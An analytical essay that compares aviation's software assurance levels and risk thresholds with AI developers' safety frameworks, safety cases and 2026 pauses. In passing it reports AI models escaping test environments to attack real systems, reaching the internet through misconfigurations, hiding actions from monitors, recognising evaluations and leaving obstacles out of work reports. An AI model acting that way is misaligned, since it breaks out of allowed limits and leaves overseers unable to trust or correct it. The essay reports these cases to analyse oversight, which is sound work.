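If a model passes a million tests but recognises 99 percent of them, its failure rate could be 3 in 10,000, a hundred times the apparent limit. If it recognises every test, passing them all sets no limit on its failure rate. More tests of the same kind would not reveal what share the model recognises, because a model that recognises tests and a model that is safe would produce the same clean results. Forecasts of rare behaviour have the same weakness, since they start from the answers a model gives in tests.

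Tests that use past queries from real users would be harder for the model to recognise. Developers can also monitor the model after release, when its behaviour has real consequences. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming queries, so that a developer can see a failure becoming more likely before it happens. This could also reveal changes in how people use the model, but the developer would have to release it first.

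### Would a looser limit be enough?

Supporters of numerical thresholds can reply that AI doesn't need a limit as strict as aviation's 10^-9. This is a good answer for a model's failure rate, because showing that a model gives a certain kind of wrong or harmful answer no more than once in 100,000 queries takes only 300,000 queries without one. At a billion queries a day, the same limit would allow 10,000 failures a day. Such a limit therefore suits failures that people can notice and correct, such as a wrong refund, better than failures that could kill thousands.

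A looser limit doesn't make the risk of a catastrophe testable. Few people would accept a one-in-100 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people. Even with that limit, a regulator would need 300 years without such an attack to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk was within it, so the regulator would have to rely on a risk model.

Whether a risk model can test a limit depends on where the limit is set. In the ransomware scenario, a limit of $5 million a year would be below almost the entire range of estimates, so the regulator could conclude that the harm was too high. A limit of $500 million would fall inside the range, and the result would depend on whether the regulator used the most likely value or a more cautious one. A limit of $5 billion would be above the simulated experts' range, but if the true harm were ten times what they estimated, as some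 of the human answers suggest is possible, the top of the range would be $17.5 billion. A limit of $100 billion would be above even that higher range, but it would hardly restrict anyone, since estimates of the cost of all cybercrime, not just one kind of ransomware attack, are in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Rough numbers work better for harms that happen often. The ransomware baseline implies 10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year. If investigators counted 1,000, they would know within a year that the estimate was wrong. They would have to allow for victims who conceal attacks to protect their reputations. To blame the increase on AI, they would also need to know how many attacks would have happened without it.

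Murray and colleagues argue for publishing rough estimates for a different reason, that stated numbers let experts identify exactly where they disagree. The pilot study supports this argument, since it traced the disagreement to a specific question that researchers can investigate, namely what hacking puzzles reveal about real attacks. If the experts had described the risk only as "moderate", both groups might have agreed and never discovered their differences. Rough estimates can also help people decide which danger to address first, as in Ashmore's example of the program and its mechanical backup.

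Using the same estimates to decide whether a model passes is riskier. Suppose a regulator prohibited the release of any model that would give criminals more than a 50 percent chance of success at the step in the pilot study. A model that could solve the hardest task would be banned under the first group's estimates and allowed under the second's, even though the threshold, the model and the test results were the same. If the developer chose the experts, it could largely determine whether its own model passed.

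## Are developers' safety frameworks the closer match to design assurance levels?

The experts in the pilot study disagreed about how much a model that solves hard hacking puzzles would help a criminal. A developer can still decide in advance that any model able to solve such puzzles needs stronger safeguards, without settling that dispute or estimating the probability of an attack. Aviation treats software similarly. If a program could destroy an aircraft, its makers must develop it to level A, but they don't have to provide a failure rate for it.

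Safety frameworks are therefore a closer match to design assurance levels than numerical risk thresholds are. Both frameworks and assurance levels require more effort where a failure would be more severe, but they apply that principle very differently. An industry committee wrote aviation's objectives, and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft whose maker hasn't met them. AI developers write their own requirements, revise them often, and mostly judge for themselves whether they have complied.

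### What the frameworks contain

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers typically test their models during training and before and after release. Their policies also set conditions for halting if the safeguards are inadequate.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The other two cover AI systems that could plausibly sabotage important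 work and those that automate or dramatically speed up research.

At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to use classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. The policy also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to taking alone. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, and its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case depends largely on the dangers that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

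OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in one of these if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* connects the company's practices to Californian and European law.

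Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It covers deliberate misuse and treats misalignment and automated AI research as a single domain. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, approves of the stronger security standard, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But it finds that the new governance section is thin and leaves most decisions to the company's judgement.

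### The comparison, part by part

| | Design assurance levels | Developers' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a level? | The worst failure condition the software could cause in its aircraft | Mainly what a model can do, or could help someone do |
| When do people assign it? | Early in design | Usually after training, from tests; sometimes earlier, from forecasts |
| What does it require? | A fixed list of objectives, up to 71 at level A | Safeguards against misuse, theft and misalignment, or an argument that the risk is acceptable |
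| Who writes the requirements? | A joint industry and government committee | The developer |
| Who checks? | Company engineers, some of them acting for the FAA, and the FAA itself | Company staff, with outside reviewers in some cases |
| Who can refuse approval? | The FAA | The developer's executives and board |

Developers' safety frameworks do resemble design assurance levels, because both let a company act on the severity of what might happen, which is usually easier to judge than its probability. Anthropic does not have to estimate how many people want to build a biological weapon before it protects a model that could help them. Similarly, an avionics company does not have to estimate how many errors remain in its code.

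Both systems also require more independent checking where the harm would be more severe. DO-178B requires far more of it at level A than at level C. Anthropic requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in certain cases involving its most capable models.

However, design assurance levels change much more slowly than developers' frameworks. RTCA has issued four editions of DO-178 since 1982, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when developers are still learning what their models can do, but it also means a model may have to meet different requirements at release than when its training began.

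### Ability instead of function

Flight-control software is level A because of the job it does. The same code in a seat-back screen with no connection to the controls could be level E. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on the job it is given. Developers of general-purpose models don't know every job customers will give a model, so they classify it by what it can do.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is a partial exception, because it depends on how heavily people rely on an AI system and what they give it access to. A model used to write birthday messages would not meet the threshold, but the same model might if it could alter the training of its successors. This threshold is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to a functional hazard assessment.

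The difference in triggers leads to a difference in timing. Avionics engineers know that the elevator computer needs level A software before anyone has written a line of it, so they can build the required checks into the work. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and the tests may miss abilities that users later find. Suppose a model produces a working attack in 5 percent of attempts. Someone who lets it try 50 times, and can tell which attempt worked, will succeed with a probability of

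1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 percent.

A developer that allowed only one attempt per task would greatly underestimate what such a person could do. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

The original policy had also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin intended to let tests give warning before a larger model crossed a threshold. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin. It lacked techniques to predict the margin with confidence, so it used rough predictions instead. RTCA's committee had the same problem when it tried to quantify software errors.

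Anthropic has since declared a threshold met before observing the ability. On 10 November 2026, it said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the previous day's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest released model. In that card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model itself had not met the threshold.

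A company can meet this threshold if AI doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic gives an example in which the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the methods each improve threefold in a normal year. Together they give a ninefold improvement, so doubling the rate would mean two such years in one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold.

METR, which read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, calculated from its figures that progress had already accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Because the estimate is so close to 2, a small error could change the answer. Anthropic also could not measure how fast models had improved until they appeared, and by then the research behind them would be over.

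Acting on a forecast avoids that delay and brings Anthropic closer to aviation practice. But avionics engineers must show a regulator how they classified a hazard. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for readers to judge the decision, and that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date.

### No complete requirements to check

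Avionics testers can check a program against a list of requirements, such as the five-degree limit on elevator movement. Nobody can write a comparable list for a model that must respond to any question. "Do not help anyone build a weapon" is a reasonable requirement, but testers would still have to decide which of a million chemistry answers break it.

Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution, which describes how its models should behave. Its plans for the automated-research threshold include logging all critical development work and using AI to look for training data or processes that conflict with the constitution. This resembles the tracing that avionics engineers do, but it stops at the training data because nobody can yet trace a sentence of the constitution to particular weights in the trained model.

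Developers therefore concentrate on particular harmful abilities and on the safeguards around the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's current framework, objects that the sections on safeguards barely specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. A framework that requires only "a classifier" would accept one that misses one in 10 dangerous requests as well as one that misses one in 10,000. A design assurance level, by contrast, sets how thoroughly engineers must check a program.

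Anthropic has set itself one target for thoroughness, which was to have an internal system that could find ways past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run against its biological weapons classifiers.

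Beating the outside participants doesn't show how many weaknesses remain, but the overlap between the two searches could give a rough idea. Suppose the internal system finds 60 weaknesses, outsiders find 40, and 30 appear on both lists. The internal system has found three quarters of the outsiders' weaknesses. If it has also found three quarters of all weaknesses, there are

60 ÷ 0.75 = 80

in total. The two groups have found 70 between them, which leaves about 10. In practice both groups would probably find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones, so the true number left could be much higher. Separately written programs fail to be independent for much the same reason.

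### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests indicated large advances in coding and cybersecurity by Astra, a then-unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on the test results and expert assessments.

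Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The definition contains no test score. OpenAI could not attack real power grids to see whether Astra met the definition, so people had to judge what success on practice targets implied.

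OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, acting when it could not rule the level out. The FAA takes a similar approach to single failures, and neither rule requires a probability estimate.

The framework did not yet specify safeguards for a Critical model and required OpenAI to halt further development until it specified them. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs.

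In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would receive the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The closest equivalent in aviation would be a manufacturer that built a flight computer, discovered that its software belonged at level A, and only then worked out what level A should require. OpenAI had some excuse, since nobody had built such a model when it wrote the framework. It could also limit the danger by giving different people different versions, whereas an airline can't give some passengers a safer version of the computer that controls the plane's elevators. But within four weeks OpenAI itself ran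 the tests, interpreted the threshold, devised the safeguards and approved the release.

Using a classifier to restrict a model's answers resembles using monitors in aircraft. Aircraft monitors work well because they can be small and have precise limits, whereas a classifier has to recognise dangerous requests in ordinary language, including requests disguised to get past it. Developing the classifier rigorously would help, but assessors would also need to keep attacking it.

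### Test scores as limits

Some developers put numbers into their rules. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The model also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure.

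Anyone with the test questions can check limits this loose. By the formula for a clean test, 60 refusals in a row show with 95 percent confidence that a model answers fewer than one in 20 such queries. But the result applies only to the kinds of queries in the test. A model at that limit would answer 50,000 of every million restricted requests, and the limit would be the same whether the answers were harmless or could help kill thousands of people.

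OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different measure for thresholds that all developers would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the n words of a passage the probabilities p1 to pn, then

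perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better prediction gives a lower number. Developers can measure it cheaply and precisely, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. One difficulty is that laboratories divide text into different pieces. Suppose a model gives a 12-word sentence a total probability of 10^-12, so that its perplexity per word is 10. If another laboratory divides that sentence into 16 pieces and its model gives it the same total probability, the perplexity per piece is only

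10^(12/16) ≈ 5.6.

Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from letting a model reason in steps. According to InfoCom, the values OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't verify. Even a perfect measurement would show how well a model predicts text rather than how much harm it might do. Perplexity's role would be like that of computing power in the EU's AI Act.

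### Safety cases

A developer can also make a safety case, which argues directly that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases when deciding whether to develop or release a system.

A safety case has to state the reasoning that DO-178C leaves out, including why the evidence supports the conclusion, but it need not contain an overall probability or follow a standard list of objectives. This suits a new technology, since nobody yet knows which list of objectives would make an AI model safe. Anthropic's policy has moved toward safety cases. Earlier versions assigned AI Safety Levels with set safeguards, which looked more like design assurance levels. The current version recommends that developers make "a strong argument" at each threshold,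 because Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be needed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and the investigation of incidents of unintended model behaviour. Scrutiny would come earlier than under the 2025 framework, where most safeguards apply at release. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

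The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby had raised related concerns in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They worried that AI developers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories for predicting a model's behaviour from their evidence. They also warned that critical systems need confidence many orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that doing more of what suits everyday systems is not rigorous enough.

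The boundary matters because a safety case applies to a specific context. An argument that a model is safe in a chat window does not cover the same model when a company connects it to a payments system. AI developers have no equivalent of aviation's certification of the complete aircraft.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured as a safety case for the danger of misaligned models. It argues for eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained its current models, and tests of those models. Each of the four claims only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

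Several pieces of moderate evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model has a hidden flaw, and each of the four pieces of evidence cuts the odds to a third. If the pieces are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 percent. If all four rest on the same observation, the assessor should cut the odds only once, which leaves a probability of 25 percent. A model that recognises when people are testing it could undermine more than one of Anthropic's supporting claims, and the report lists this possibility among its limitations.

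Claude, Anthropic's own family of models, also reviewed the assessment, and the August report includes that review. The review may reveal gaps that people have missed, but it cannot count as independent evidence that Claude models are safe. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment, assessors must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

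### Who checks from outside

Someone has to be able to reject a safety case. Britain's nuclear inspectorate could reject the one for the protection software at Sizewell B. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about a Risk Report, unless it depends heavily on comparisons with competitors.

Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version of the report, and publishes an opinion on its reasoning and redactions. Anthropic asks for the opinion within 30 days, which may be after it has made its decision. It is unclear whether the November declaration makes such a review compulsory, because Anthropic did not say that any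 existing model had crossed the threshold.

METR reviewed the relevant part of the August report anyway and concluded that the public version understated how much progress had accelerated. Readers of that version could not have discovered this themselves, which shows what outside reviewers can contribute. But METR had no power to make Anthropic act on its conclusion.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not assess whether the resulting decisions were right. Reviewers who checked only procedures on the 737 MAX could have confirmed that Boeing had carried out a hazard assessment for MCAS and still not noticed that the assessment was wrong.

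Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees, would see more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with them. The arrangement is nearly the reverse of the FAA's, in which a manufacturer's own employees carry out reviews for the regulator. Embedded evaluators should be less inclined than those employees to share the designers' assumptions, but they will know the systems less well. Unless the law gives them a right to be there, they also depend on the company's continued cooperation.

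The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, encourages similar checks across the industry. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so an auditor who finds a serious problem can't use it to keep a model off the market.

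Amodei wants legislation to provide that power. Under his proposal, as Mathur describes it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block a model's release, internal use or even training if the risk was unacceptable. Regulators would then have authority over AI similar to the FAA's over aircraft, but they would still need a standard for deciding which risks to accept. Altman and Brockman's proposal does not specify who would enforce its limits or what role governments would play.

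## What does aviation's experience predict for each approach?

A regulator with the power to block a model would still have to choose between numerical thresholds and graded frameworks. Neither has been used in AI for long enough to show which works better, but aviation has used both for decades. The table gives predictions for each approach based on aviation's record, along with the evidence that would count against each prediction.

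| Approach | Prediction | Basis in aviation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | It helps people divide a total risk and see the assumptions behind it | Concorde's certifiers split their limit among 100 assumed failure conditions | Regulators adopt a limit, and safety spending and hidden assumptions stay as they were |
| Numerical threshold | Where nobody can check the number, approval comes to depend on how developers work | RTCA found no trustworthy error rates for software and set objectives instead | A regulator decides on estimated probabilities alone, and later harm matches the estimates |
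| Numerical threshold | Estimates settle just under the limit | Indirect: common mistakes in manufacturers' calculations made aircraft look safer | Estimates show no cluster below the limit |
| Graded framework | Most failures come from wrong requirements or a wrong classification | The Warsaw overrun and the 737 MAX crashes | Investigators mostly find that developers skipped or botched a safeguard the framework required |
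| Graded framework | It works best with slow change and long service | Software levels have run from A to E since 1992 | A framework keeps its levels through several generations of models without serious failures |
| Graded framework | It needs an authority able to refuse approval | The FAA certifies the aircraft | Developers repeatedly hold back profitable models while competitors go ahead |

Anyone making these predictions now already knows what happened in 2026, so a match with recent events is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

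### Do estimates settle just under a limit?

The developers that SaferAI graded had stated no probability of harm, so we can't learn much about numerical thresholds from the events of 2026. Most of the evidence has to come from older industries.

That evidence is mixed even for the first prediction, because a number can expose an assumption without anyone correcting it. Concorde's limit rests on an arbitrary count of 100 failure conditions, and the FAA still uses the limit even though this is publicly known.

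The claim that estimates tend to fall just under a limit rests mainly on an argument about incentives. Koessler and colleagues make this argument for AI but offer no data. The nearest evidence from aviation is the FAA's 1982 complaint that manufacturers multiplied probabilities that were not independent, but carelessness would explain those mistakes just as well as a desire to meet the limit.

A regulator with enough estimates could test the claim. It would count those between half the limit and the limit, and those between a quarter and a half. If the limit had no influence, an estimate in this range should be about as likely to fall in one group as in the other. Suppose 16 of 20 fall in the upper group. The probability of 16 or more doing so by chance is

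(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2^20 ≈ 0.6 percent.

Honest engineers also stop adding safeguards once a design meets the limit, so a cluster of estimates just under the limit wouldn't prove that anyone had manipulated the figures. To tell the two explanations apart, the regulator could ask a second team to estimate the same risks without knowing the limit. If the second team's figures were typically three times higher, the first team's would look suspect.

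Some industries reduce the incentive to produce an estimate just under the limit. Koessler and colleagues describe a British rule, now common elsewhere, that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable. If the risk is between the upper limit and a lower one, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An estimate just under the upper limit therefore doesn't end the operator's obligations. Critics find the rule vague and say it can hold back innovation.

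Capability thresholds create the same temptation. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the company itself argued that this prospect gave it a reason not to declare a threshold reached. Boeing had a comparable reason to class an MCAS failure as "major".

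Some recent declarations went against that incentive. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in September 2026, and in November it classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model at the High level for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi gave the company credit for admitting this. Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its automated-research threshold is weaker evidence, because by then its policy no longer called for a pause at that threshold.

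### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment. Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

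Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, and the promise then lasts only as long as the lead. The second is when all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, which the old policy reserved for a higher level, is now only a recommendation to the whole industry.

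This fits the prediction that a graded framework needs an authority to enforce it. An avionics company can't drop level A just because a rival has, since the FAA would refuse to certify an aircraft with either company's software. A rule that binds everyone removes the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic was worried about.

But the old pledge was less firm than many readers thought. Williams and Freund note that the first version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, while the second also allowed them when a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders concluded the company had broken its word. Williams and Freund had never thought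 a pause likely. They prefer an open change to a promise the company would not have kept, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Another explanation for the change, unrelated to enforcement, is that some of the old requirements were bad. Karnofsky felt they distorted the company's safety work, and Anthropic had come to see fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". A regulator might have had to rewrite them too, which would support the prediction about slow change instead. RTCA wrote its objectives after decades of experience with flight computers, whereas Anthropic was trying to specify safeguards for models that nobody had built.

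### The failed tests of summer 2026

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models also breached real systems in misconfigured evaluations. By late November, Google and Meta had reported tests in which models did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* notes that the intrusions had led to no significant consequences so far.

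Part of this record fits the prediction about requirements and classification. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and no model had that classification in July. Astra, the first to receive it, was not involved in the break-in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model could therefore attack a real company from inside a test without reaching the level that required safeguards during development. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

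Anthropic's policy had a gap in the same place. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, but version 3.0 removed the references without explanation. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer expected cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe. Yet in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for developers that would cover four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations. Its own policy still had no cyber threshold in July. The summer's intrusions show that a policy about catastrophes can leave out smaller failures that would give early warning. Because the intrusions were not catastrophes, they don't show that Anthropic was wrong to leave cyberattacks out of such a policy.

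Other failures don't fit this pattern. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The requirement to contain the model was right, but someone had implemented it badly. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found misconfigured services and unknown flaws in open-source software, and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet.

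Outside reviewers found faults of the same kind. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research discovered a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the groups had not verified this.

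These cases count against the simple form of the prediction. Wrong requirements may be the main problem in aviation's record only because its checks on code catch most other mistakes. AI developers do not yet have checks that good, so they should expect both wrong requirements and badly executed safeguards.

### Pauses without a regulator

The best evidence against the need for an authority is that both companies have stopped work voluntarily, at considerable cost. In August, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped many other research tasks until they could meet stricter security standards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the standards caused significant costs and delays. They also put the burden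 of proof on researchers, whom OpenAI expects to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) linked that decision to security concerns. OpenAI later said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

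On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks, to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delays costly and said no safety incident had prompted the postponement. The company had listed its shares eleven days earlier and had strong reason to please investors. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

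Competition did not prevent any of these decisions. OpenAI slowed down in August even though Meta was speeding up, according to the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. This is more restraint than a strict reading of the prediction allows.

However, OpenAI had a strong interest of its own in stopping. Its agents had attacked another company, and agents that escape from a test can also damage their developer's systems. A developer has less reason to stop when the danger is that a stranger will misuse its model years later. The pauses so far have also lasted only weeks. A harder test would be for a company to hold back a finished model for a year because it judged the model too dangerous, even after a competitor released a similar one.

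The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's own tests had shown that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was better in some cases at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The release may have been reasonable, because the model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards. But no outsider had the authority to examine the same results and require the company to wait.

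Process evidence may not be enough without such authority. The thezvi newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* questions whether a law could define a risk report that a determined company couldn't satisfy on paper. It adds that embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that developers promised. It also quotes Amodei, who agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

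The pauses more clearly support the prediction that grading works best when change is slow. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework dates from 2023 and that OpenAI's models are now approaching or crossing its thresholds. OpenAI released one version of Astra in September, shelved the next and released a third in November, so no version had much of a service record before its successor was ready.

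Developers have begun to treat speed as a hazard in itself. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish proposals on the pace of development by that date, because rules about dangerous releases may not be enough. Amodei wants legal speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. In aviation, major changes arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so a two-week wait brings AI only slightly closer to the conditions in which grading has worked.

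### A combined scheme, worked through

A regulator can combine the two approaches by using a numerical risk limit to decide where to set the capability thresholds, and then enforcing those thresholds. This is roughly what Koessler and colleagues recommend.

Suppose the regulator allows each developer's models a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It gives an equal share to three pathways, which are biological attacks, cyberattacks on essential services, and loss of control over an AI system. It keeps the rest in reserve:

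3 × (3 × 10^-4) + 10^-4 = 10^-3 per year.

Its risk model for biological attacks assumes one serious attempt every 20 years, or 0.05 per year. Experts estimate how much an AI model at each level of ability would raise the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| What the model can do | Increase in the chance of success | Added risk per year without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer textbook questions | 0.1 percentage points | 5 × 10^-5 |
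| Correct a novice's mistakes | 0.5 percentage points | 2.5 × 10^-4 |
| Guide a novice through the whole process | 4 percentage points | 2 × 10^-3 |

Only the third level exceeds the pathway's share of 3 × 10^-4, so the regulator sets the capability threshold there. It can also calculate how good the safeguards must be. They have to stop at least

1 − (3 × 10^-4 ÷ 2 × 10^-3) = 85 percent

of the attempts that would otherwise succeed because of the model. Suppose the developer aims for 90 percent, which would bring the added risk down to 2 × 10^-4.

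Testers can check a figure like that. If about 30 skilled teams independently try to get the model's help and all fail, the formula for a clean test gives the regulator 95 percent confidence that the safeguards stop at least 90 percent of such attempts. This assumes real attackers are no better than the testers. Checking the overall limit directly would require 3,000 years without a disaster.

The scheme has turned a number that nobody can check into a verifiable requirement, but only by relying on two guesses, the 0.05 attempts per year and the model's effect on each attempt. If attempts were ten times as frequent, even a model that only answered textbook questions would add 5 × 10^-4 per year and need safeguards. The regulator would spend most of its time examining tests and safeguards and little of it on the original number, roughly as the second prediction suggests.

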